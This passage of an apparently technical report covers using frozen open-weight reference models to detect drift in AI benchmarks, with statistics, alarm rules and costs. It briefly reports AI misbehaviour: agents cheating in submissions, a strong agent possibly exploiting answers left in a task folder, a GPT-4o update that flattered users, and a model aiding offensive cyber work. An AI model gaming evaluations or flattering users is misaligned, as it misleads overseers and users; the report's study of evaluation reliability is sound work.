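A frozen stack can't reveal faults in newer engines, so an evaluator who upgrades the engine for target models can run the reference on both versions, keeping the harness and tasks fixed. This helps only with target models that the evaluator runs itself, because a closed model runs on its developer's own stack and the open-weight reference does not.

### When the hardware is retired

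GPUs wear out, and an old container may not run on newer ones. An evaluator can therefore run the reference model many times on both the old and new hardware during the same weeks and record the difference between the average scores. Laboratories use a similar overlap when they switch to a new batch of control material.

It helps to change the software and hardware separately. If the new GPUs need a newer engine, the evaluator can often run that engine on the old GPUs first, then move it to the new ones. The engine is probably the bigger risk. When Pape and colleagues repeated some of their tests on a different type of GPU, the spread between engines was about the same, up to 17.2 points. Yuan and colleagues' results suggest that calculating in 32 bits would remove most of the difference between GPU types. Calculating this way roughly doubles the memory and time needed, although their method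 saves about a third of the memory by storing weights in 16 bits and converting them as needed.

If the old hardware fails before this comparison, the evaluator can still do a partial check with the stored probabilities by feeding an old output through the new stack and comparing each token's probability with the stored value. The model generates no new text, so one early reversal can't spoil the comparison. Pape and colleagues measured these differences in log probability, where 0.1 is a change of about 10%, and found that most engines stayed within 0.01 of the standard software. A rebuilt reference that differed by 0.1 would deserve investigation. The check would not reveal a broken tool-call parser or a lower token limit, because it bypasses both. As far as published studies show, nobody has tried it on a long-running reference model.

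### Detecting changes behind an interface

An evaluator who rents a model can't inspect the stack, but can look for signs that it has changed. Chauvin's *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* describes a method for hosts that return log-probabilities. The evaluator sends the same very short prompt every hour, asks for one token and records the log-probabilities. These vary a little because of rounding, so the method tracks their average. Checking GPT-4.1 every hour costs about $0.14 a year.

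Many hosts don't return log-probabilities, so Chauvin and colleagues also developed a method that needs only text. They try thousands of short prompts at low temperature and keep those for which the first token varies. On these prompts, two tokens are almost equally likely to come first, so even a slight change to the model is likely to alter how often each appears. If "yes" used to come up in about half of the replies to a prompt and now comes up in nearly all of them, something has changed.

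Both methods found changes that companies had not disclosed. They also found one that was public but easy to miss. Together AI had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model with twice as many parameters. Programs that requested the old name kept working but got answers from the new model.

An alarm of this kind means that the model or its stack has changed, but benchmark scores may not move, because the methods can detect small changes that may make no practical difference. The evaluator's next step is to re-run the reference model on the benchmark. One-token probes can also miss faults that appear only in long answers, such as a lower token limit.

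Companies' own labels are a weaker guide. OpenAI used to return a "system fingerprint" with each reply, meant to identify the configuration that produced it. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, collected 69,600 of these over two months, using the same prompt and settings each time. Four of the six model names were dated versions that users might expect to stay fixed, yet each returned between 37 and 163 different fingerprints. This doesn't prove that the models' behaviour changed, because OpenAI doesn't say exactly what the fingerprint covers. But it changes so often that evaluators can't use it to tell which changes matter. OpenAI has since marked the fingerprint as deprecated and left it out of its newer interface.

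Ristea and Mavroudis suggest that companies could instead run models in secure hardware that signs each reply with a record of the weights and settings. That would give a closed model something like a hash, but only if its developer agreed to build the system.

### Open weights or a dated closed model?

A dated snapshot of a closed model, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, is the main alternative to an open-weight reference. It is easier to use and may be closer in ability to the newest models. The harness also calls it through the same kind of interface as closed target models, so it can reveal faults in how the harness handles errors and delays.

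However, its developer can withdraw it, as happened to some of the models METR wanted to re-run. Michaelov and colleagues cite an early study of ChatGPT by Lingjiao Chen and others, which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Performance on a test of recognising prime numbers differed by up to 60% between versions. Both GPT-3.5 versions are now unavailable, so nobody can repeat that part of the study.

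A model name without a date is even less reliable. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, then reversed the update within four days. Ristea and Mavroudis note that the model was called GPT-4o throughout, so researchers who had tested it days earlier could not tell whether their findings still applied.

Open-weight models have misleading names too. In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three successive generations of Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma on five benchmarks of truthfulness, fairness and safety. Scores changed by an average of 8.0 points between generations, compared with about 2.2 expected from chance, and 47.5% of the changes were declines. On a truthfulness test, three generations of Qwen's 7-billion-parameter model scored 42.5%, 51.3% and 24.7%.

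Some of the changes may reflect the models' style more than their ability, because Fan and colleagues limited answers to 64 tokens, even with a prompt that asked for reasoning. The Yi and Gemma lines also changed size between generations. Whatever the cause, an evaluator who recorded their reference model only as "Qwen 7B" and downloaded the latest version a year later would be running a different model, and would blame the benchmark for the change. Fan and colleagues recommend recording the hash and the evaluation date with every score.

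Another institute with the exact file can repeat a run years later, if the licence allows copying. Running the file locally also keeps private tasks private, whereas every run on a hosted model sends them to another company. Epoch notes that developers' own services are the natural standard for how a model should perform, but often offer weaker guarantees of data security than independent hosts. If the target model is closed, its developer or host will receive the tasks anyway, but local reference models don't expose them to anyone else. Using five closed snapshots from five other companies instead would send the tasks to all five every time the evaluator re-ran the panel.

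## How capable must a reference model be?

A reference model that fails every task will still fail them all if the tasks become harder, so re-running it wouldn't reveal the change. This is a serious objection to using old open-weight models in frontier evaluations, where the tasks are often too hard for them. Likewise, a model that passes every task can't score higher if the tasks become easier. Even a reference with a middling score can mislead the evaluator if it works differently from the target, since a fault in the evaluation may then change the two scores by different amounts or in different directions.

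### Floors and ceilings

How much a reference's score moves depends on the kind of change as well as on the score itself. These are calculated examples for a benchmark of 100 tasks:

| Change in the evaluation | Reference at 5% | Reference at 50% | Reference at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten tasks of average difficulty stop working | −0.5 points | −5 | −9.5 |
| The grader starts accepting a tenth of failed answers | +9.5 | +5 | +0.5 |
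| Every task gets harder, cutting the odds of success by a third | −1.6 | −10 | −2.3 |

A reference model that scores near 100% is therefore best for detecting broken tasks, because it passed nearly all of them before they broke. One that scores near zero is best for detecting a lenient grader, and one that scores in the middle is best only for detecting the third kind of change, a general shift in difficulty.

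Even for a general shift, the reference doesn't have to score exactly 50%. Chance variation is smaller near 0% and 100%, which makes up for part of the lost sensitivity. If all the tasks are equally difficult, the number of attempts needed to detect a small shift is proportional to 1/[P(1 − P)], where P is the reference's score. Compared with a reference at 50%, one at 20% or 80% needs about 1.6 times as many attempts, one at 10% or 90% needs about 2.8 times as many, and one at 2% needs about 13 times as many.

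A reference model can earn a moderate total score and still fail all the hardest tasks. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench in July 2026, the best result for an open-weight model at the time, but it could not complete the benchmark's hardest levels, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. If the software that verifies those levels broke, Kimi K3's score would stay the same while a stronger model's fell. ExploitBench also records which milestones a model reaches on the way to a working attack, as NIST shows in its results. A weak model can therefore gain or lose some credit on tasks it never finishes, which makes it more useful as a reference than it would be under pass-or-fail scoring.

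### The correction factor

An evaluator who wants to correct a new model's apparent gain can write the correction as

$$\text{corrected gain} = \Delta_{\text{target}} - b\,\Delta_{\text{reference}}$$

The first term is the target's lead over last year's model, and the second is the change in the reference's score over the same period. The factor b is how many points the evaluation's changes moved the target's score for each point they moved the reference's. In the opening example, the new model gained six points and the reference gained four. The real gain is two points if b is 1, four if b is 0.5, and zero if b is 1.5.

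The factor equals 1 only if both models react the same way, and the evaluator usually doesn't know its value. Measuring it directly would require running the target on both the old and new versions of the evaluation, which would make the reference unnecessary.

The value of b also depends on the fault. Suppose the reference scores 50% and the target 80%, and apply the three changes in the table. Broken tasks lower the target's score by eight points and the reference's by five, so b is 1.6. The lenient grader raises the target's score by two points and the reference's by five, so b is 0.4. The general increase in difficulty lowers the target's score by about seven points and the reference's by about ten, so b is about 0.7. These values assume that each change affects both models in the same way on each task. Real models can differ more, and b can even be negative, as when METR's new harness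 lowered GPT-4o's time horizon and appeared to raise Claude Sonnet 4.5's. If the reference's score doesn't change, no value of b will produce a correction.

The choice of scale matters too. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models design machine-learning experiments. Its main score divides the computing time human experts needed to reach a result by the time the model needed, so a score of 2 means the model needed half as much. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's score fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the weaker Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057.

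Suppose an evaluator had used Opus 4.5 as the reference and Opus 5.0 as the target. The target's score fell by 0.58 and the reference's by 0.083, so b is 7. Adding the reference's loss to the target's new score of 0.54 would give 0.62, far below the true 1.12. The two falls were similar as proportions. The reference kept about 40% of its score, and dividing 0.54 by 0.40 gives a much closer estimate of 1.35. Neither fall was statistically significant with only four tasks, so the experiment can't establish the right correction, but it shows how badly subtraction can fail when two models are far apart in capability.

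Laboratory chemists call a reference material commutable if it reacts to a change of method as real samples do. For AI evaluations, this requires b to be close to 1 on the chosen scale. Evaluators can test this by running recent target models and the reference on both versions of the evaluation, but only for one change at a time, because a reference may react as the target models do to a new memory limit but not to a new grader.

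### Faults that a weaker model would miss

Some faults affect only strong agents. Suppose an update cuts the time limit for each run from eight hours to four. A weak reference that stops after an hour will be unaffected, but a target that keeps improving its work for six hours may score much lower. Or suppose a new task environment contains the answers in an obscure folder. If only a strong agent searches thoroughly enough to find them, its score will rise and the reference's won't.

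Both examples rest on reasoning, and there is some evidence that such faults can affect weaker models more. Jaffe and Sherburn gave each run up to 120 hours. Only 1.3% of the models' runs reached that limit, mostly from weaker models, including five of o3's 48 runs and four of Kimi K2.5's. Weaker models also broke the rules more often. An AI auditor, whose findings people confirmed, found cheating in the final submissions of 10% of Kimi K2.5's runs and in none from the four strongest models. Jaffe and Sherburn had designed the tasks and prompts to discourage cheating, so strong agents might find more loopholes in a less carefully designed benchmark.

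Refusals are better documented. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one of *TasteVal*'s eight tasks, and Jaffe and Sherburn left out Fable 5.0 because it refused so often. Open-weight models tend to have looser safeguards, at least in some areas. NIST reports that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than US reference models, and The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 helped with offensive cyber operations without objecting. If the developer of a closed target tightened its refusal filter, the target's score on biology or cyber tasks could fall while an open-weight reference's score stayed the same. Evaluators can avoid mistaking this for a loss of ability by counting refusals separately. Jaffe and Sherburn treated refusals as missing data and checked the effect by scoring every model on the remaining seven tasks. Opus 5.5's score barely changed, from 2.30 to 2.25.

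A weaker reference can also have problems that the target doesn't. In the same study, 45% of the errors in the evaluated models' connections were malformed replies, all from Kimi K2.5 and Kimi K3. If Kimi were the reference, a fault in how one host formats replies might lower its score and lead an evaluator to wrongly correct the scores of models on other hosts. GPT-4 and GPT-4o also needed a simplified scaffold, much as GPT-2 and GPT-3 would have in METR's tests.

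### Why middling models make the best opponents

The best evidence on choosing a fixed model comes from research on the fixed opponents, or anchors, in benchmarks such as Arena-Hard. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai et al., 2026) tested 22 models as anchors on the 750 requests in Arena-Hard v2.0. Five grading models each compared every pair of models on every request, making 866,250 comparisons in total. The paper then checked how closely the ranking from each anchor matched the ranking from all the comparisons.

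The strongest and weakest models made the worst anchors. With DeepSeek-V3 as the grader, the ranking anchored on Gemma 3 27B, a middling model, ordered about five of the 231 model pairs differently from the full ranking. The ranking anchored on o3, the strongest model, ordered about 21 pairs differently, and the one anchored on Llama 4 Maverick, a weak model, about 20.

On about 500 of the 750 requests, o3 beat every other model. If models A and B both lose to o3 on a request, the result doesn't show which is better. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a comparison informative if A and B get different verdicts against the anchor (here, o3). By this measure, 55% of the comparisons against o3 were uninformative. Even the best anchor, o3-mini, left 39% uninformative.

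These losses make small differences between models hard to detect. Suppose A does better than B on 55% of the requests where they get different verdicts. An evaluator needs 617 such requests to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Getting that many takes a benchmark of about 1,010 requests with o3-mini as the anchor, or about 1,370 with o3, while Arena-Hard has only 750.

Drift detection has the same problem with tasks that a reference always fails. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that ten requests and a few other models were enough to identify the least informative anchors. An evaluator might similarly be able to screen a possible reference on a small sample of tasks before running a full baseline, although ten tasks would give only a rough idea of its score.

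Other parts of the result don't carry over. A middling anchor beats about half of the other models, but it doesn't necessarily pass about half of the tasks, as a reference for general shifts in difficulty should. On an old benchmark that every model now finds easy, the middle-ranked model might score 97%. Nothing in the experiment changed over time, so it also can't show which anchors would have revealed a new grader or a broken tool. The two roles also conflict as models improve. Don-Yehiya and colleagues say the choice of anchor "cannot be static", because the anchor has to stay close to the models it ranks. A reference, however, has to stay the same long enough to build up a history.

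### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

An open-weight reference can be only as capable as the best open-weight model. Estimates made in 2026 of how far that model trails the newest closed models range from about two months to ten. They differ partly because they use different rules to measure the gap.

Epoch AI compares open-weight and closed models using its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of eight points, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The average lag was four months if an open-weight model counts as having caught up with an older closed one unless the closed one is significantly better. The lag grows to six months if the open-weight model must have the higher score. For example, Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 151.6, below the 153.5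 of Gemini 3 Pro, from the previous November, so it fails the second test but would probably pass the first.

Epoch's earlier estimate, covering January 2023 to October 2025, was about three months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The increase to four months could therefore be due to uncertainty in the estimates.

The date of the comparison also matters, because an open-weight model falls further behind every day until a better one replaces it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured this lag on a fixed version of an index. When Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November 2026, it matched a closed model from 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind, which matters to evaluators whose rules restrict which countries' models they can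 run.

The gap also varies by skill. The UK's AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a closed model from four months earlier on narrow cyber tasks, but only one from seven months earlier on longer exercises, where an evaluator would most need a strong reference. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a similar lag for GLM-5.3. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap at about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates from METR's data that open-weight models are 4.4 months behind and that closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long. At that ratio, if the best closed model can manage 12-hour tasks, the best open-weight one can manage tasks of about seven hours.

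Across 17 benchmarks, the lag was roughly four to six months on public ones and eight to ten months on private ones. Epoch also notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, and suggests that their developers may tune them more heavily to public ones. CAISI, which uses its own set of evaluations, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. An evaluator with private tests of dangerous abilities should probably expect a lag closer to eight months than four. The lag will be longer still for evaluators who test models before release, because all these estimates compare released models.

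### When new models outgrow the reference

FrontierMath Tier 4 shows how quickly models can move through a benchmark's useful range. The best score was about 5% at its launch in July 2025. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. Epoch made a large revision to the benchmark in June 2026, so some of the rise may be due to repaired problems. If the best score had risen steadily in log-odds over the 14 months between the two scores, it would have taken about six months to go from 20% to 80%.

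A frozen model stays as sensitive as it was during this time. If it scored 50% on the revised Tier 4 in June, it should still score about 50% in September, and a general change in difficulty would still shift its score. But the newest models now pass many problems that it always fails, and its results can't reveal a new fault in those problems. Evaluators also replace a benchmark once new models pass nearly all of it, and an old reference model may score near zero on the harder replacement.

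An open-weight model that was five months behind the frontier when chosen would be about 17 months behind after a year. Evaluators can limit this lag by adding the best open-weight model to the panel about every six months and keeping the older ones as its weaker members. The newest model then covers the hardest tasks that any open-weight model can do, while the older ones have the longest records of results. For tasks that none of them can do, evaluators can use known solutions or a dated closed model.

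### Replacing a reference

The evaluator needs a baseline for a new reference model before retiring the old one, and can get it by running both in the same sessions for several months, as laboratories do with two lots of control material. Without this overlap, the evaluator would miss any change made to the evaluation between the old model's last run and the new model's first, and the change would become part of the new baseline.

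Detecting later drift requires only the new baseline. Comparing scores across years also requires adding up the changes measured with successive references. Suppose the second version of a benchmark is 0.4 logits harder than the first, measured with reference A, and the third is 0.3 logits harder than the second, measured with reference B. The third version is then 0.7 logits harder than the first, regardless of which reference is the better model.

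Every link adds error. If each measured change has an independent standard error of 0.15 logits, the sum of five changes has a standard error of 0.15 × √5, or about 0.34 logits. For a model scoring 80%, that is about five percentage points. Systematic errors accumulate faster because they don't cancel. If the references react less than frontier models do and understate every change by 0.1 logits, the total after five changes is off by 0.5 logits, or about eight points.

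Open-weight models have an advantage over laboratory controls here because a stored model never runs out. The evaluator can occasionally run reference A on both the first and latest versions and compare the result with the chain's total. This works as long as A still passes some of the tasks and the first version still runs.

*TasteVal* uses a chain of three references (GPT-4, the best human attempt at each task, and Opus 5.0), although its purpose is to measure models of very different ability. A single reference would not be enough, because the score depends on how much computing time the model and the reference each needed to reach the same result. If a model never matches even the experts' first submission, comparing it with them can't show how far below them it is. If it beats their best result, the comparison shows only how quickly it reached that result.

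Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare each model with the reference closest to it in release date, then convert the result into human units:

1. They find models that score between 0.05 and 3 against both of two neighbouring references.
2. For each of these models, they divide its score against the older reference by its score against the newer one. A model that scores 0.8 against the experts and 0.4 against Opus 5.0 implies that the Opus reference is twice as efficient as the experts.
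3. They average these ratios separately for each task, using the geometric mean.
4. They multiply a new model's score by the ratio. If the ratio is 2, a score of 1.5 against Opus 5.0 becomes 3 against the experts.

The ratio between two references varied up to ninefold from task to task, so a single conversion factor for the whole benchmark would have been badly wrong on some tasks. Opus 5.5's final score of 2.30 has a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval includes uncertainty in the conversion ratios, but most of its width comes from the choice of tasks. The trend depends much less on the chain. Jaffe and Sherburn repeated the analysis with other rules for choosing the linking models, and with every model compared directly with the experts. The median estimate of the doubling time for recent scores stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 months in every variation.

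This method has the advantage of keeping old scores fixed when new models arrive, whereas an item response model would usually revise them all. But the references are saved runs, so they can't be used to detect a later change in the evaluation. *TasteVal* also relies on a closed model, Opus 4.8, to write the code for every experiment. If Anthropic withdrew it, new models would have to work with a different coder from the one used in the saved runs. Re-running the references with the new coder would measure the effect of the change, but GPT-4 is closed too, and the human experts have already seen the tasks. Two open-weight models in the study, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, score 0.59 and 0.45 against the experts, well within the range that the chain can measure. An evaluator who stored their weights now could run them with both Opus 4.8 and its replacement while Opus 4.8 is still available.

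## How small a change can be detected, and how is its cause found?

A fixed model's score varies a little each time an evaluator tests it, so the evaluator has to know the normal variation before interpreting a change. With 800 runs per session, the evaluator can reliably detect only shifts of about five points or more between sessions. Detecting smaller shifts takes thousands of runs or a long series of sessions.

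### The error of a reference's score

Suppose a reference model passes task i with probability p. One attempt scores 1 or 0, so its variance is p(1 − p). This is zero for a task that the model always passes or always fails, and 0.25 for a task that it passes half the time. If the evaluator runs the task K times, the average of those attempts has variance p(1 − p)/K. Averaging over n tasks gives

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{v}{nK}}$$

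where v is the average of p(1 − p) over the tasks. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, derives the same result for a single run of each task. Differences in difficulty between tasks do not appear in the formula, because the tasks are the same in every session. Published error bars that include those differences, like METR's, are therefore too wide for checking a reference.

With 200 tasks, four runs of each and v = 0.15, the standard error is √(0.15/800), or about 1.4 percentage points. The difference between two such sessions has a standard error √2 times as large, or about 1.9 points.

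Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a general formula for the smallest change that an evaluation can reliably detect. For one model on the same tasks it reduces to

$$\delta = (1.96 + 0.84)\sqrt{\frac{2v}{nK}}$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing a real change of size δ. In the example, δ is about 5.4 points. Halving it takes four times as many runs:

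| Change to detect | Runs per session | Runs per task, with 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 235 | 1–2 |
| 5.4 points | 800 | 4 |
| 3 points | 2,600 | 13 |
| 2 points | 5,900 | 29–30 |
| 1 point | 23,500 | 118 |

The assumed variance of 0.15 is realistic but slightly pessimistic. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran open-weight coding agents ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The standard deviation of the overall score for a given set-up ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. By the formula, these figures imply a v of 0.02 to 0.16, with 0.11 at the median. At 0.11, the 800-run sessions would detect a change of 4.6 points. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a two-point change takes about nine passes through all 500 tasks, or 4,500 runs, which is close to the figure in the table.

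An evaluator should estimate v from the results on each task, not from the spread of a few total scores. If the model passes a task in c of K runs, the estimate for that task is

$$\frac{K}{K-1}\cdot\frac{c}{K}\left(1-\frac{c}{K}\right)$$

so three passes in four runs give 0.25. In a simulation by Wang with 100 questions and five runs, the estimate based on total scores was far less reliable, with a variance about 500 times as large.

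Evaluators still need to repeat runs when they set the temperature to zero. Bjarnason and colleagues found that the variation between runs never fell at temperature zero and sometimes rose. One agent's average score also dropped from 31.4% to 20.4%, so the setting changed what they were measuring.

Repeated runs help more when testing one reference model at two dates than when comparing two different models. For a benchmark of 198 questions, Miller calculates that going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference between two models from 13.2 points to 7.5. Further repeats would help little, because some questions suit one model better than the other. Under the same assumptions, the smallest detectable difference for one model at two dates falls from 11.5 points to 3.6.

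Adding runs to a session does not reduce noise that affects the whole session. Suppose server load shifts all the scores in a session up or down by about one point. Two sessions will then typically differ by 1.4 points from this alone, and a change under about four points can't be reliably detected, however many runs each session contains. An evaluator can check for this noise by comparing the actual spread of session scores with the 1.4 points the formula predicts. Anthropic advises running agent evaluations at several times of day and on several days, which averages out some of this noise.

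### What a baseline saves and a correction costs

Comparing today's session with the average of M earlier ones reduces the error of the difference to

$$\sqrt{\frac{v}{nK}\left(1 + \frac{1}{M}\right)}$$

Using ten earlier sessions of 800 runs each as the baseline, instead of one, lowers the smallest detectable change from 5.4 points to 4.0. An unlimited baseline would lower it only to 3.8, because the new session has its own noise. A long baseline can reduce the runs needed in each new session by at most half, and only if nothing in the evaluation changed while the evaluator was collecting the baseline.

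Subtracting the reference's change from a target's gain adds the reference's noise to the result. In the opening example, the target gained six points and the reference four. Suppose each of the four scores came from 800 runs with the same variance. The 95% interval for the target's gain then runs from 2.2 to 9.8 points. Subtracting the reference's change lowers the estimate to two points and widens the interval, which now runs from −3.4 to 7.4.

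Even if the evaluation shifted both models' scores equally, subtracting the reference's measured shift improves the target's estimate on average only when the true shift is larger than the error in measuring it, which is 1.9 points here. An evaluator who subtracts every small shift will usually make the target's score less accurate. Running the reference four times as often would halve its error and narrow the corrected interval from ±5.4 points to ±4.2.

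### Changes that cancel out

A steady average can hide tasks that have moved in opposite directions. Suppose an update breaks ten of the 200 tasks and makes ten others trivial. If the reference model used to pass the first ten every time and fail the second ten every time, its total stays the same, but the individual results show 20 reversals. An unchanged task has at most a 1 in 128 chance of going from four passes to four failures, or the reverse, so 200 unchanged tasks would produce fewer than two such reversals on average.

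With one run per session, counting the tasks that changed is not enough, because results can vary between runs even when the settings are the same. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of web-development agents, compared pairs of runs with identical settings at temperature zero and found that 11.5% of tasks flipped between pass and fail in one pair and 12.7% in another.

The direction of the flips is more informative. If accuracy has not changed, a flip is equally likely to go either way. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) used this to test compressed versions of open-weight models on about 25,000 questions. Two versions of Llama 3.1 8B flipped on similar shares of questions, 8.7% and 9.0%. The flips almost exactly balanced in the first version, but in the second, roughly 1,240 answers went from right to wrong and 1,040 from wrong to right. Accuracy fell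 by only 0.8 percentage points in the second version, but a fall that large would happen by chance only about once in 60,000 comparisons.

If the evaluator has several runs of each task, a method from clinical psychology can help to identify which tasks changed. Psychologists use the reliable change index to decide whether a patient's score has moved by more than measurement error. For a task, it is

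$$\text{RCI}_i = \frac{\hat p_{i,\text{new}} - \hat p_{i,\text{old}}}{S_{\text{diff}}}$$

where the top line is the change in the task's pass rate and S is the standard error of such a change. A value beyond ±1.96 counts as a reliable change. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 the same 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times each. The newer model scored only 1.6 points higher, but the index classed 11.0% of questions as improved and 10.3% as worse.

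These were two different models, so the result does not show how much a fixed reference's scores would change. The index also flags too many questions of medium difficulty, because it uses the same value of S for every question. For the Llama pair, S was 0.085, so a change of two correct answers in ten was enough to flag a question. If a model gets a question right half the time, its score would change that much by chance in about half of all comparisons. Cacioli tested whether chance could explain the counts by shuffling the version labels. The counts for Llama exceeded what shuffling produced, but in a second comparison, between two Qwen models, the number of worsened questions did not. An evaluator with a fixed reference can check for chance more simply by counting how many tasks the index flags between two sessions when nothing has changed.

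Grouping tasks can reveal a fault that affects only some of them. Kübler and colleagues look for the benchmark with the largest drop relative to its noise, then correct for having searched several benchmarks. One compressed model lost only 0.1 points across all six benchmarks, which was well within chance (p = 0.21), but its largest drop on a single benchmark was not (p = 0.01). For a reference model, the groups could be tasks that share a programming library, a tool or a grader.

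### When to raise an alarm

An evaluator who checks a reference every week has 52 chances a year of a false alarm. The table compares five rules for weekly sessions of 800 runs, assuming a well-measured baseline and a standard deviation of 1.4 points. The figures follow from the normal distribution and standard results for control charts. The last two columns give the average delay in detecting a lasting shift.

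| Alarm rule | False alarms if nothing changes | Delay, 1.4-point shift | Delay, 2.7-point shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beyond two standard deviations | One every 22 weeks | 6 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Beyond two, confirmed the same week by a repeat on the same side | One every 970 weeks | 40 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Beyond three standard deviations | One every 370 weeks | 44 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Cumulative sum | One every 465 weeks | 10 weeks | 4 weeks |
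| Betting test | At most a 5% chance, ever | 9 weeks, if the shift is there from the start | 3 weeks, if the shift is there from the start |

The two-standard-deviation rule would raise at least one false alarm in 91% of years, compared with 13% for the three-standard-deviation rule. Repeating the session after each warning adds only about 5% to the number of runs and prevents nearly all the false alarms. But this method is slow to confirm small shifts because the repeat often looks normal, as happened in the Australian laboratory that missed its gentamicin drift.

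The cumulative sum adds up small deviations that point the same way:

$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + x_t - 0.5)$$

Here x is the week's deviation from the baseline in standard deviations, and the alarm goes off when C reaches 5. In a normal week C tends to shrink, though it can't go below zero. If the reference model scores one standard deviation above the baseline every week, C grows from zero by 0.5 a week and reaches 5 in the tenth week. A second sum tracks drops in the score.

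The betting test is closely related to the cumulative sum. In the version in the table, the gambler's money is multiplied each week by e raised to the power x − 0.5, so the logarithm of the money changes as C does, but without the floor at zero. One game bets on a rise and another on a fall, and the alarm goes off if either turns $1 into $40. The gambler loses money while nothing is happening, so for a 1.4-point shift, every quiet week before the change adds about a week to the delay in detecting it. The cumulative sum avoids this by in effect restoring the gambler's money to $1 whenever it falls below that, but it gives up the lifetime limit on false alarms. Varying the size of the bet, as Li's test for graders does, reduces the losses.

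Li also compared the betting test with a cumulative-sum rule on re-graded answers. The cumulative-sum rule raised false alarms on 8% of streams and detected a slightly more lenient grader on only 8%. The betting test detected the new grader on 97%, with fewer false alarms. The table gives no reason to expect so large a gap. One possible reason for it is that single answers are much noisier than weekly averages, and a cumulative sum barely responds to any shift smaller than the amount it subtracts at each step.

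All of these rules depend on an accurate baseline. A baseline averaged from four sessions is typically off by half a standard deviation. An error that large would make the cumulative sum raise a false alarm about every 38 weeks instead of every 465. More charts also produce more false alarms. With five references on ten benchmarks, even the three-standard-deviation rule would raise a false alarm about every eight weeks.

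### Finding the cause

After an alarm that a second session confirms, the evaluator can work through the possible causes, starting with the checks that need no new model runs:

| Step | A changed result points to | An unchanged result rules out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Re-grade the reference's stored outputs | The grader | A grader change that affects answers like these |
| 2. Replay the known solutions | A broken environment or test | Missing files, dead links and failed installations on the solution's route |
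| 3. Run the reference on the old and new harness in the same week | The harness update, if only the new version scores differently | The update, if both versions have shifted equally |
| 4. Check the inference stack: file hashes, stored token probabilities, failed requests, a second engine | The model's software, hardware or host | Altered weights and numerical faults, but not a broken tool-call parser |
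| 5. Read transcripts from the tasks that moved most | Whatever those tasks share, such as a website or library | A common fault visible in those transcripts |

The steps can reveal more than one cause. Once a fault is repaired, the reference model's score should return to its baseline. If it doesn't, evaluators keep looking for other causes.

Kübler and colleagues give an example of the fourth step. A compressed version of Llama 3.3 70B scored 17.7%, compared with 57.2% for the original. When they ran some of the same tests in another inference engine, the drop was much smaller, so most of the loss evidently came from a bug in the first engine rather than compression.

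The third step is the most expensive. An evaluator can save money by re-running only the tasks whose scores fell furthest, provided that the same tasks are re-run on both the old and new versions of the harness. Some of those scores fell by bad luck and will recover on any new run. If the tasks are re-run only on the old harness, the evaluator will see the scores rise and blame the update, even if it was harmless. Re-running them on both versions keeps this recovery from biasing the comparison.

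### What it costs

Question-and-answer benchmarks are cheap to repeat. Li reports paying about $0.0002 for a call to a small model with 600 tokens of input and 30 of output, and $0.0016 for a strong one. Models that reason at length cost more, but an answer of 10,000 tokens would still cost only one cent at an assumed $1 per million tokens. Cacioli ran 80,000 trials of models with seven to eight billion parameters on a single 16-gigabyte graphics card.

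Agent tasks cost far more. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, ran two relatively cheap models, Qwen-3.5 Plus and MiniMax-M3, three times on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 100 from the harder SWE-bench Pro. Their average costs give these estimates, alongside two based on assumed prices:

| Benchmark | Cost per run | 800 runs | 5,900 runs |
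|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers, small model | $0.0002 | $0.16 | $1.20 |
| Long reasoned answers (assumed) | $0.01 | $8 | $59 |
| SWE-bench Verified, Qwen-3.5 Plus | $0.12 | $96 | $710 |
| SWE-bench Verified, MiniMax-M3 | $0.46 | $370 | $2,700 |
| SWE-bench Pro, MiniMax-M3 | $0.87 | $700 | $5,100 |
| Tasks lasting many hours (assumed) | $10 | $8,000 | $59,000 |

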